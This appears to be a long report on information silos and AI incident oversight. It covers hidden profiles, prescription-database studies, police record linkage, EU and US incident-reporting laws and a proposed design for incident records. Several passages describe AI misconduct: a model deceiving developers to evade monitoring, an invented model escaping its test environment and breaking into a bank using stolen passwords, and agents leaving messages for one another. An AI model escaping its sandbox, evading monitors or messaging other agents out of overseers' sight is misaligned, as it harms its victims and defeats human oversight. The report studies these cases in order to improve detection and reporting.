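People who meet to make a decision can choose badly even when they have all the information they need between them. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose the candidate with the most good points. When the researchers divided the same information so that each member saw only some of that candidate's good points, fewer than a quarter of groups did.

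Psychologists use the term "hidden profile" for a group decision in which the facts everybody knows favour the wrong answer, and the right one appears only if members combine what each of them alone knows. Suppose three reviewers at an AI company have time to investigate only one of two accounts, and all the warning signs are equally serious.

| Warning signs | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
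| Known to all three reviewers | 1 | 3 |
| Known to only one reviewer | 3 (one each) | 0 |
| Seen by each reviewer before they meet | 2 | 3 |
| Held by the group as a whole | 4 | 3 |

Each reviewer arrives thinking that B is worse, so a quick vote would be unanimous and wrong. Discussion may not correct it. Suppose that each reviewer has a 50% chance of mentioning any particular sign. A sign that *n* reviewers know then comes up with a probability of

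1 − 0.5^*n*,

which is 87.5% for a sign known to all three and 50% for a sign known to one. To see that A is worse, a reviewer has to hear both of the signs that only the other two know, which happens one time in four. The meeting will mostly consist of people telling each other what they already know about B, and they may well leave more confident than they arrived.

*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups and found the same pattern. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew. They did equally well face to face and through a computer, so moving a meeting to a shared chat channel is unlikely to help by itself.

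The factor of eight applies to puzzles that the experimenters designed so that the shared facts were misleading. It doesn't measure how often a real organisation's records are arranged this way. The June 2001 meeting about the USS *Cole* was similar in some ways, but some people there believed that the rules forbade them to speak, an obstacle the students did not have.

### Databases that doctors may or must consult

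The largest body of evidence on search costs comes from American efforts to control opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers. Patients can get more opioids than any one doctor would prescribe by visiting several doctors, which is known as doctor shopping. Each doctor sees one ordinary request, and the pattern appears only when someone combines the prescription records. Nearly every US state has therefore set up a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database where doctors can look up the controlled drugs a patient has already received.

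Early programmes generally did not require doctors to check the database, and few did. In Florida, fewer than one physician in ten had created a login after a year. In Rhode Island, officials estimated after two years that doctors used the database for only 10% of prescriptions. Some states then made checking mandatory. When New York did so in 2013, daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

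Buchmueller and Carey (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, used this difference between states to test whether checking a prescription database affected prescribing. Between 2007 and 2013, seventeen states introduced a database without requiring doctors to use it, and ten states began requiring doctors to use one, nearly always one that already existed. In each half-year, the researchers examined the prescriptions of about 950,000 people on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled Americans. They compared how prescribing changed in states that adopted a law with how it changed over the same period in states that did not.

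Optional databases had almost no measurable effect, and the few changes that appeared did not suggest that the databases were working. Requiring a look-up had clearer effects, shown in the table and taken from Buchmueller and Carey's 2017 working paper.

| Measure | Change after states required a look-up |
|---|---|
| People taking any opioids | Down 2.4% |
| Opioid users with overlapping prescriptions | Down 6% |
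| Opioid users with five or more prescribers in six months | Down 8% |
| Opioid users with five or more pharmacies in six months | Down 16% |
| Opioid users on very high daily doses | No change |
| Opioid poisonings | Small fall that could be chance |

The researchers found few signs that states that passed these laws had different trends beforehand, which is some evidence that they were not already improving. Use of antidepressants and statins, which few people abuse, did not change.

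The ten laws also differed in when they required doctors to check a patient's record. Five applied to every setting and every opioid, whether or not the doctor was suspicious. Three required a check only if the doctor was already suspicious, and two covered only pain clinics or a single drug. The five broad laws seem to have reduced excessive quantities most, although some of the differences could be chance, and even the weaker laws reduced doctor shopping. Ukert and Polsky (2023) found that only the broadest requirements reduced prescribing to working-age people after emergency department visits. This makes sense because doctors often need the record to become suspicious.

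### Whether the information or the inconvenience made the difference

Requiring doctors to look up a patient's opioid history in a database gives them information, but it also makes an opioid prescription more trouble to write. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson (2024), in *Hassle Costs versus Information*, tried to separate the two effects in Kentucky, using insurance records of emergency department visits. They compared patients who had recently taken opioids with patients who had not. The database contained no opioid history for the second group that could discourage a doctor from prescribing, so if prescribing fell for them too, information was not the reason.

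Prescribing fell for both groups, but it fell more for patients with a history of opioid use, and most for those with signs of misuse. In their 2022 manuscript, Alpert and colleagues attributed 69% of the overall decline to hassle and 31% to information. This split assumes that the inconvenience affected doctors' prescribing equally for patients in the two groups who had similar diagnoses. The method also counts as hassle any decline that occurred because the requirement reminded doctors that the state was watching, which may have led some to prescribe less.

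Because of the inconvenience, doctors prescribed fewer opioids to new patients with conditions such as low back pain, for which the drugs are not clearly appropriate, but kept prescribing them for conditions such as fractures, for which they are. Much of the apparent benefit of finding a record in the state comparison may therefore come from making a risky decision less convenient.

Two randomised trials in Minnesota tested what makes doctors check the prescription monitoring database. Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, directly reduced the effort this takes. They gave about half of 43 primary care clinics, chosen at random, access to the database from within the patient's electronic record, without a separate login. Among the 309 clinicians who agreed to share their data, average searches per month rose from 8.8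 to 14.8 in the clinics with the new tool, and from 6.6 to 6.9 in the others. The tool increased searches by 60% after allowing for the different starting points.

Effort therefore seems to matter more for searching records than it did for asking colleagues in Borgatti and Cross's study. However, the tool also reminded clinicians to check patients with several recent opioid prescriptions, so some of the increase may have come from the reminder. In January 2021, during the trial, Minnesota introduced a legal requirement to search. Searches rose in both sets of clinics, but by considerably less than the tool had raised them, so a law that people can ignore may increase searches less than a convenient tool does, at least at first.

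In 2023, clinicians who did not search Minnesota's prescription monitoring database still wrote 32% of the state's opioid prescriptions. *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing* (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 7,872 clinicians who were not following the rules. A third received emails about the legal requirement, a third received emails about the clinical benefits, and a third received none. Over the next 60 days, 38% of those emailed about the legal requirement did what the email asked, such as opening an account or searching more often, compared with 26% of those emailed about the clinical benefits and 12% of those who got no email.

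Neither email affected a combined measure of the clinicians' risky opioid prescribing, even though some of the extra searches concerned patients with a history of risky prescriptions. Sacarny and colleagues suggest several reasons. Doctors had become more careful since the earlier studies, and these clinicians prescribed few risky opioids to begin with. People who avoid a database for years may also be the least likely to change their minds because of what it contains. And there were few extra searches compared with the number of patients taking opioids.

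The trial suggests that the number of searches alone is a poor measure of success. Clinicians found more records but, on average, made much the same decisions. The two NHTSA employees likewise made much the same decisions after reading the trooper's report. The trial's data could not show whether clinicians used the records in other ways, such as to advise patients about overdoses.

### Patients who went elsewhere

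Buchmueller and Carey found signs that patients in states that required a look-up got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states, where a doctor would not see their full history. Other patients may have turned to illegal drugs. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found fewer deaths from natural opioids after states restricted supply, but more deaths from heroin, synthetic opioids and cocaine after laws that included access to the databases. States often passed these laws because their drug problem was getting worse, and illegal synthetic opioids were spreading at the time, so the laws may not have caused the increase.

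The Australian state of Victoria also made look-ups mandatory, around the time national rules on subsidised opioids became stricter. According to *Prescription opioid supply‐restricting policies and hospital use by people prescribed opioid medications*, opioid-related emergency visits then declined among people prescribed opioids, while visits related to other substances rose at first. Neither change was statistically significant when the researchers used a different definition of the patients affected. A 2025 review, *Opioid deprescribing*, adds that the databases can strain trust between doctors and patients and leave pain undertreated.

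*Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws* notes that studies of fatal overdoses have had mixed results. The evidence that required look-ups reduce doctor shopping is much stronger than the evidence that they save lives. An organisation that checks only its own records could easily miss harm that has moved elsewhere, for instance to another company's chatbot.

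### Police computers with and without new routines

Police departments provide a similar test of whether a better record system is enough. *Information Technology, Organization, and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Garicano and Heaton, 2010) followed US departments from 1987 to 2003, when most of them bought their first computers. Computers alone did not reduce crime or increase the share of crimes police solved.

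Departments did better when they combined computers with a set of practices called Compstat, which the New York police introduced in 1994. Under Compstat, managers meet often to review current crime figures for each area, answer for the results in their own area, and use the figures to decide where to send officers. In the 2007 version of the study, Garicano and Heaton found that departments using the whole set solved 2.2 percentage points more of their crimes. The individual practices had no such effect by themselves. But the researchers acknowledge that well-run departments may have been more likely to adopt Compstat, which would make the true effect smaller.

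They also found that departments recorded about 10% more offences when they used computers to keep records, with the increase mainly in crimes such as larceny that often go unreported. Better recording can make an organisation look worse even if the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. An AI company that improves its incident log should expect a similar increase, and outsiders who compare companies by incident counts could penalise the most careful one.

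*Crime is Terribly Revealing* (Mastrobuoni, 2020) comes closest to testing linkage. Milan's two police forces, the Polizia and the Carabinieri, swap sectors of the city about every six hours, so which force handles a robbery is close to random. In 2008 the Polizia began using KeyCrime, a program that looks for robberies by the same people. According to the University of Essex, it compares details such as the robbers' build, clothing, weapons and vehicles, and combines them with interviews and camera footage. The program then predicts where and when the group will strike next, and patrols receive the predictions.

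The Carabinieri had access to the same information about each crime but did not use the program. The two forces did equally well on the first robbery in a series, when there was no earlier robbery to link it to. Mastrobuoni found that the Polizia were 8 percentage points more likely to solve later robberies, a large difference when the two forces together solved only 14%. The Polizia's advantage appeared only after staff had updated the predictions with the latest robbery, which took about a day. Both comparisons make it unlikely that the Polizia were simply the better force.

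This is strong evidence that an organisation can gain from linking records that others also hold but leave separate. The study cannot show how much of the gain came from the linking, because the Polizia also got predictions and instructions on where to patrol. Milan's robbers were also unusually suitable for the method, because about 60% of those the program had linked to earlier crimes struck again within a week, and only about 13 groups were active in a typical month. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022) cautions that crimes with fewer witnesses and less camera footage may be harder to link, and that criminals could become less predictable as more police forces use such programs.

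### What carries over to AI companies

Requiring people to search and also changing their routines usually does more than access alone, which often changes little. This probably holds for AI companies, because their reviewers have much the same reasons to skip a search as busy doctors do. It also fits the case of the FBI staff on loan to the CIA, who had access but no clear duty to search.

The studies of prescription laws are most relevant to deciding when to make a search compulsory. A company rule that reviewers must search other teams' records whenever a case looks serious would resemble the laws that applied only when a doctor was suspicious. In the worked example of three joined signals, no single signal looks serious enough to act on, so reviewers following such a rule might never join them. Requiring a search on every case of a certain type avoids this problem, but it takes much more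 time unless software does the searching.

The Kentucky result suggests that the effect of a required search also depends on which decision it delays. Doctors had to search before taking the risky step of prescribing, so both the information and the inconvenience encouraged caution. At an AI company, the risky step is often to close a case or let a test continue. If reviewers must complete a long search before escalating a case, the inconvenience will push them towards closing it. NHTSA's screeners faced this kind of obstacle. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts instead puts the work on whoever wants to continue.

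The comparison with doctors is limited because a doctor knows the patient's name and makes one query, and five prescribers in six months is a fairly plain sign of trouble. A reviewer at an AI company may not know that a second account exists, and may find only ambiguous conversations in it. Milan is a better model for users who return after a ban, since each new account adds details to compare, but a poor one for someone who uses one account and plans one attack.

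Language models could remove much of the effort of retrieving information, because they can read the articles that the Air Force's analysts never opened. The outside investigators at OpenAI used AI agents this way, but their investigation was not an experiment, so it doesn't show whether human readers would have done better or worse. An agent that sends its supervisor only a conclusion could also recreate the hidden profile, because facts that only the agent has seen would never reach the person who decides.

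None of these studies shows that better searching prevents rare disasters. Buchmueller and Carey could not detect a clear effect on poisonings even with records of nearly a million people, and an AI company will have far fewer attacks to count. The company could still learn a good deal by requiring a random group of reviewers to search, then comparing how often each group finds a related record and how often that changes the decision. The Minnesota emails show why it would need to measure both.

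## What AI incident-reporting laws collect and who can see it

An AI company can search only its own records, so it may never learn that another company has had the same problem. Incident-reporting laws could help by letting one official see reports from many companies. Whether they do depends on which events companies must report and where the reports go.

The four most important sets of incident-reporting rules in December 2026 are two articles of the European Union's AI Act and two US state laws. Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with Article 55. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

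| Rules | Deadline for a first report | Who receives it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Authorities in each country where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office | Not in practice until December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU, Article 55 and the code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | Yes |
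| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority for the 24-hour reports | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |

The New York deadline and recipient are the ones Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act in December 2025.

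### Which duties companies already have

Companies were due to start reporting under Article 73 in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, but the article will cover few systems until those rules apply. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies may therefore never have to report incidents involving some older systems.

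Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce this duty a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duty began, enforcement starts in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

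California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The state's Office of Emergency Services runs a portal where developers and the public can report incidents in confidence, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

### Harms count, but most warnings do not

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared this definition with others and concluded that it leaves out near misses.

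California's law uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

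Only the fourth kind of event can be reportable before anyone is harmed. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's legislators first planned to tie reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final act adopts California's definition.

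If the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened in California today, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to report it. Eight victims died, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and OpenAI had not lost control of its model. A similar shooting in Europe could be reportable under the code, which gives companies ten days to report a death that their model contributed to, but the duty would begin only after somebody had died. The conversations that a dozen OpenAI employees debated in June 2025 would not have been reportable anywhere.

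The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Under the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, companies are asked to include patterns of near misses only when they report a serious incident that seems related. A company that has had only near misses therefore has nothing to report. None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the message board that its staff saw in May 2026, since the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

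California has one other route for early warnings. Normally every three months, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An official might learn of a worrying test this way, but only if the company assessed the risk and chose to include the test in its summary.

### What a report contains

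Under the code, the first report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to officials. The company records anything it doesn't yet know. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final version, with a root-cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

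The Commission expects companies to track warning signs before they learn of an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises its reasoning that by then these signs are often "dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost". This expectation may be the most useful part of the duty, because it gives companies a reason to keep records they could search themselves.

The form for these reports is less helpful because, as act legal points out, it lacks a clear field to show whether a report is a first, intermediate or final one. An official with several reports from one company could struggle to tell an update from a new incident. The incident dates may not help either. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so one company could enter the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped.

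### Many recipients and few links between them

The European Union's *Article 73* (2024) requires a report to the authorities of each member state where the incident occurred, so an incident in five countries could produce five files. Each receiving authority enters its own reference number on the European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). National authorities must also notify the Commission of serious incidents, so Commission staff could combine the five files, but they would first have to work out that all five concerned the same event.

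The July amendment reduces this problem for some systems. If the same company made both a high-risk system and the general-purpose model inside it, the company will usually report to the AI Office alone. The same applies to systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must then promptly inform the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where people were harmed. An authority elsewhere that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to look into it, and may wait up to four months to hear whether the office will act.

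A single event can also fall under two sets of rules. Suppose a software firm builds a high-risk system for ranking emergency calls on another company's general-purpose model, and a caller dies after the system wrongly marks the call as minor. Once the postponed rules apply, the software firm would report to a national authority under Article 73, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office under Article 55. The first report would identify a product by its EU database number, serial number or software version, while the second would name a model, and no common number would link them. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover Article 55 reports.

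Financial firms report major computer incidents under a separate EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which creates another set of files. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the AI Act requires a second report from these firms only if the incident involves fundamental rights.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The state's Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but neither is required to. The list of recipients does not include foreign regulators. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, directs officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety,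 the developer's cybersecurity and national security before sharing a report.

In the EU, officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documents they need for their work from the authorities that supervise AI. But when the AI Office investigates an AI system under its new powers, it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which could make it hard to use the same evidence in, for example, a criminal investigation.

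### An invented break-in in two countries

An example shows how these rules fit together. A Californian company is testing an unreleased model on long programming tasks. On 1 December 2026 the model leaves its test environment, finds stolen passwords online and uses them to enter the systems of a bank in Austria and a furniture maker in Portugal. It copies a few files from each. Nobody is injured and nothing stops working. On 3 December the company discovers what happened.

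Article 73 does not require the company to notify the Austrian or Portuguese authorities. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and even if they did, a model under test is not a high-risk system on the European market.

Article 55 is harder to apply. The code covers "the entire model lifecycle" and lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, among the events to report within five days. If the company has signed the code and plans to release the model in Europe, it should probably report to the AI Office by 8 December. But its lawyers would have two good arguments against this. First, the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Second, the Act's definition of a serious incident, which takes precedence over the code's wording, lists harms and doesn't mention breaches as such. The company might still have to report if the copied files contained personal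 data, since copying that data could infringe fundamental rights. The case for a duty to report would be weaker still if the company never meant to release the model. Constantin raised a similar doubt about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

California's definition probably doesn't cover the event either. Nobody was hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The only remaining criterion is deception, and a model that merely found an open route to the internet has not deceived its developer. If it had hidden its actions from the company's monitors, the company would still have to decide whether this had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York's law uses the same definition but has not yet taken effect.

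The victims have their own reporting duties, but they don't know that an AI model was responsible. The bank must tell its financial supervisor if the intrusion counts as major. Either business may have to inform a data-protection authority if personal data leaked.

| Possible recipient | Does anyone have to tell them? | What they would see |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Office | Probably, if the model is meant for the European market, but the company could dispute it | Both break-ins, if the company has identified both victims |
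| Austrian and Portuguese AI authorities | Not under Article 73 | Neither, unless someone passes on a report |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not | Neither, except perhaps in a quarterly summary |
| The bank's financial supervisor | Yes, if the intrusion is major | The Austrian break-in, by an unknown attacker |
| Portuguese police | Not under the AI laws | The Portuguese break-in, if the furniture maker goes to them |

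The AI Office is therefore the only authority with a realistic chance of seeing both halves of the incident, and that chance depends on a duty the company could contest. Even a full report from the company might be hard to match with the bank's. The code's list doesn't specifically include the stolen passwords or the network addresses that the model used, though a thorough company might report them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made their connection through this kind of detail. If the company has not worked out whose systems its model entered, the AI Office won't know that the bank was the victim, and the Austrian supervisor won't know who attacked it.

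In California, a small change in the outcome would change whether the company has to report. If the model had also switched on a saw at the furniture factory and a worker had lost a finger, the company would very likely have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, even though the model would be no more dangerous and the company's mistakes would be the same.

### Public registers and private exchanges

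Anyone can search the public registers of AI incidents, unlike the confidential files. The AI Incident Database collects events in which an AI system is implicated in "an alleged harm or near harm", a broader definition than the EU's. It accepts reports from the public and encourages contributors by ranking them on a leaderboard. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on reputable news media. The monitor records both incidents, which the OECD defines as involving actual harm, and hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

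Because so many entries begin as news stories, the registers mostly contain what journalists could find out. In the invented case, one newspaper might report a break-in at an Austrian bank and another might report one in Portugal. If neither story mentioned AI, the registers' editors would have no reason to add the break-ins. News stories also seldom include the logs that would show what a model did and why. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need such technical records, along with evidence of how the organisation made its decisions, to understand what caused an incident.

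Researchers have not agreed on whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. The AI Incident Database hosts several systems for classifying its entries, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection. Both problems make it risky to infer trends from the totals, as do changes in how much journalists write about AI.

Still, outsiders notice things that companies miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Under the code, companies should check incident databases, social media, and police and news reports for signs that their models were involved. A public register could make it easier for a company to learn that its model has caused harm elsewhere.

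AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to exchange some information privately, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement covers weaknesses in models, unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Companies could use it to share warnings that fall below every legal reporting threshold, but the institute found the details of how they use it unclear.

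### What authorities have received so far

No authority appears to have published how many reports it has received under these laws, or what its staff did with them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report to the legislature on the incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027. A low number of reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that few serious events occurred, that the definition excludes most of them, or that companies are not reporting. The number of reports that led an official to act would be more informative.

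Most other countries seem to be further behind. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment also found evident gaps in how countries exchange information about risks with each other. It combines incident reporting and near-miss sharing in one indicator, so a country could do fairly well at reporting incidents and still score badly. It would also have missed any confidential channels between governments.

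### The case for narrow duties

Narrow definitions have advantages. A wider duty takes up more of companies' time, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it also burdens the officials who receive the reports, particularly if people have to read each one. Officials can end up with very little time per report, like the screener at the US road safety agency who had about 44 seconds for each complaint. The code's definition of a near miss could cover almost anything. It might include a model trying a forbidden command and failing, which a large company's monitors could record thousands of times a day. If companies reported every case to the AI Office, the few that mattered would be harder to find than they are now.

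Security is another reason to limit who sees the reports. A useful report on how a model escaped has to describe the route it took, and anyone who stole the report could try that route against a company that had not yet closed it. Reports may also contain trade secrets or users' private conversations. Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak, so although secrecy creates silos, it also makes it safer for companies to write frankly.

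Fear of blame could have a similar effect. If every internal note about odd behaviour might have to go to a regulator, staff may write fewer notes, leaving both the company and the regulator with less evidence. The Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts that this will hold in practice.

Sidhu and colleagues discuss work for Georgetown University in which Dixon and Frase argue for a much broader duty to report all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. Some harms look trivial one at a time and serious only in aggregate, as in the worked example of three joined signals. Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

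The risk of flooding regulators with reports is a strong argument against sending them every failed command. It is a much weaker argument against reporting that a model has entered a stranger's computer without permission. Such cases should be rare enough for an official to read every report, so requiring an injury before a case must be reported saves the authorities very little reading. These reports could also include information that neither the bank nor the furniture maker could have supplied.

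## How to design incident and case records for AI oversight

A report on the invented break-in would help the EU's AI Office only if somebody could match it with the Austrian bank's report. Safety teams at AI companies have the same problem matching entries in their internal logs, and one record design could serve both. Each incident record describes a single event, such as a complaint about an account or strange behavior by a model under test. Staff then group the records that seem to concern the same danger into a case.

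Each element of the design addresses a failure in an earlier case. Researchers and agencies have tried some elements in other fields, but the design as a whole is only a proposal.

| Element | A failure it answers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Records with shared identifiers | GM used one part number for two different switches | Only proposed for AI |
| Automatic matching of each new record | OpenAI did not connect the Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts | Researchers tested it on hospital records and on robberies in Milan |
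| A required look-up before closing | The FBI cleared Hasan without finding 12 of his messages | Researchers tested it on doctors, with mixed results |
| A named owner | Two FBI offices each thought the other was responsible for Hasan | The FBI adopted it, but its effect is unknown |
| Escalation when weak signals accumulate | NHTSA had scattered complaints about one switch for a decade | Drug regulators use a similar method; only proposed for AI |
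| A second review of closed cases | The shooter's file may have stayed closed after OpenAI loosened its referral rule | Only proposed |
| Confidential reports of near misses | AI laws leave out most near misses | Aviation has used it for decades |

### What a record should contain

Suppose an engineer notices that an agent in a hacking test has left a message for another agent on a shared server. A useful record might look like this.

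| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and case | Record 4417, no case yet |
| When it happened | 26 May, around 14:00 (estimated) |
| When the engineer noticed | 28 May, 09:20 (known) |
| Model and software | Exact versions of the model and of the program that connects it to its tools |
| Test run and session | Run 88, agent 12 |
| User account | None (internal test) |
| Credentials | Fingerprint of a password that the agent found in a settings file |
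| What the engineer saw | The agent saved a file addressed to "the next agent" |
| Decision | The on-call lead let the run continue because the file held nothing sensitive |
| Basis for the decision | Version 3 of the escalation rule; the lead searched the test logs but not the security alerts |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording the exact model version, the times, the session, the tools an agent used and how it got access to them. Knowing the exact version lets investigators group incidents that involve the same system. The paper also recommends that developers log every change to a model and its surrounding software. Linking such a log to customers' complaints could have helped Anthropic's engineers in August 2025.

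Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which people mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, and describe what the system did without guessing at the cause. The body that receives the first report gives it a number, and every later report on the same incident uses that number. An official can then tell an update from a new incident, which is hard with the EU's current form.

A record should have a separate field for the basis of a decision, because colleagues may otherwise rely on a search that nobody made, as San Diego did in Hasan's case. A list of the databases Washington had searched would have shown that the important one was missing. The record should also state which version of the rule staff applied, so that when a company changes its referral threshold, they can find every case they closed under the old one.

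A long form would discourage people from recording anything. Software can fill in the versions, the run and the time, so the engineer only has to write a sentence or two. Sidhu and colleagues also suggest that a first report should ask only for what the reporter can reasonably know.

The record should contain a hash of the password instead of the password, which a thief could use. A hash is a string of fixed length, computed from a text, that is practically impossible to reverse. The same password always produces the same hash, so two teams or companies can compare hashes without showing each other the password. This suits long random credentials but not names. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* (Harron, Dibben and colleagues, 2017) points out that "John" and "Jon" produce completely different hashes, so a single typing error hides the match. Telephone numbers need stronger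 protection, because a thief could hash every possible number and see which one matches.

Investigators will often need the full logs behind a record, but companies may have deleted them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also had agreements with some customers not to store their data at all. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when they investigate an incident or when agents do risky work such as handling money. With a 30-day default, companies could still delete the evidence of an incident that looks harmless for the first month.

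### Matching a new record to old ones

Software should compare each new record with the old ones as soon as it arrives, because a single early search can miss most of the evidence, as it would have in Hasan's case.

Matching is easy when two records contain the same credential. A banned user who returns will usually change some details and keep others, so the software has to weigh partial agreement. The standard method comes from two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). It uses two probabilities for each field:

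- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they belong to different people.

The weight of a field is then

log2(*m* ÷ *u*) if it agrees, and log2((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)) if it disagrees.

Each additional point of weight doubles the odds that the records belong together. If *m* is 0.9 and *u* is 0.0001, agreement is 9,000 times as likely when the records describe the same person as when they describe two different people, which gives a weight of about 13. Disagreement gives a weight of about −3. A missing field has a weight of zero, and agreement on a rare value, such as an unusual surname, has a higher weight than agreement on a common one.

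Suppose a company compares a new account with one it banned last month. The probabilities in the table are invented. The device fingerprint is a combination of settings that few devices share.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Agrees? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 0.05 | 0.000001 | No | −0.1 |
| Device fingerprint | 0.9 | 0.0001 | Yes | +13.1 |
| Home town, estimated from the network address | 0.8 | 0.01 | Yes | +6.3 |
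| Language setting | 0.96 | 0.2 | Yes | +2.3 |
| Total | | | | +21.6 |

The new email address hardly lowers the total, because someone avoiding a ban will nearly always use a new one. If the company had copied an *m* of 0.9 from its ordinary customer records, it would have subtracted 3.3 points and made returning users harder to find.

A total of 21.6 means that this pattern is about 3.3 million times as likely if one person owns both accounts as it is if different people do. Even so, the match can be more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose the service has 10 million accounts, exactly one of which is the banned person's new one. Before the comparison, the odds that any particular account is the right one are 1 to 10 million. Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic record linkage*, show how to combine such starting odds with the weights using Bayes' rule, which here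 gives odds of about 1 to 3. On average, two accounts belonging to strangers will also match on device, town and language by chance.

If the company knew the person had opened the account in the week after the ban, when 100,000 people joined, the odds would rise to about 33 to 1. Restricting comparisons to a likely group is called blocking, and it also greatly reduces the computing needed. Sayers and colleagues note that comparing two files of 10,000 people means checking 100 million pairs, but only 10 million if both files are split evenly into ten regions. However, the software never compares records in different groups, so in this example it would miss an account the person had opened before the ban.

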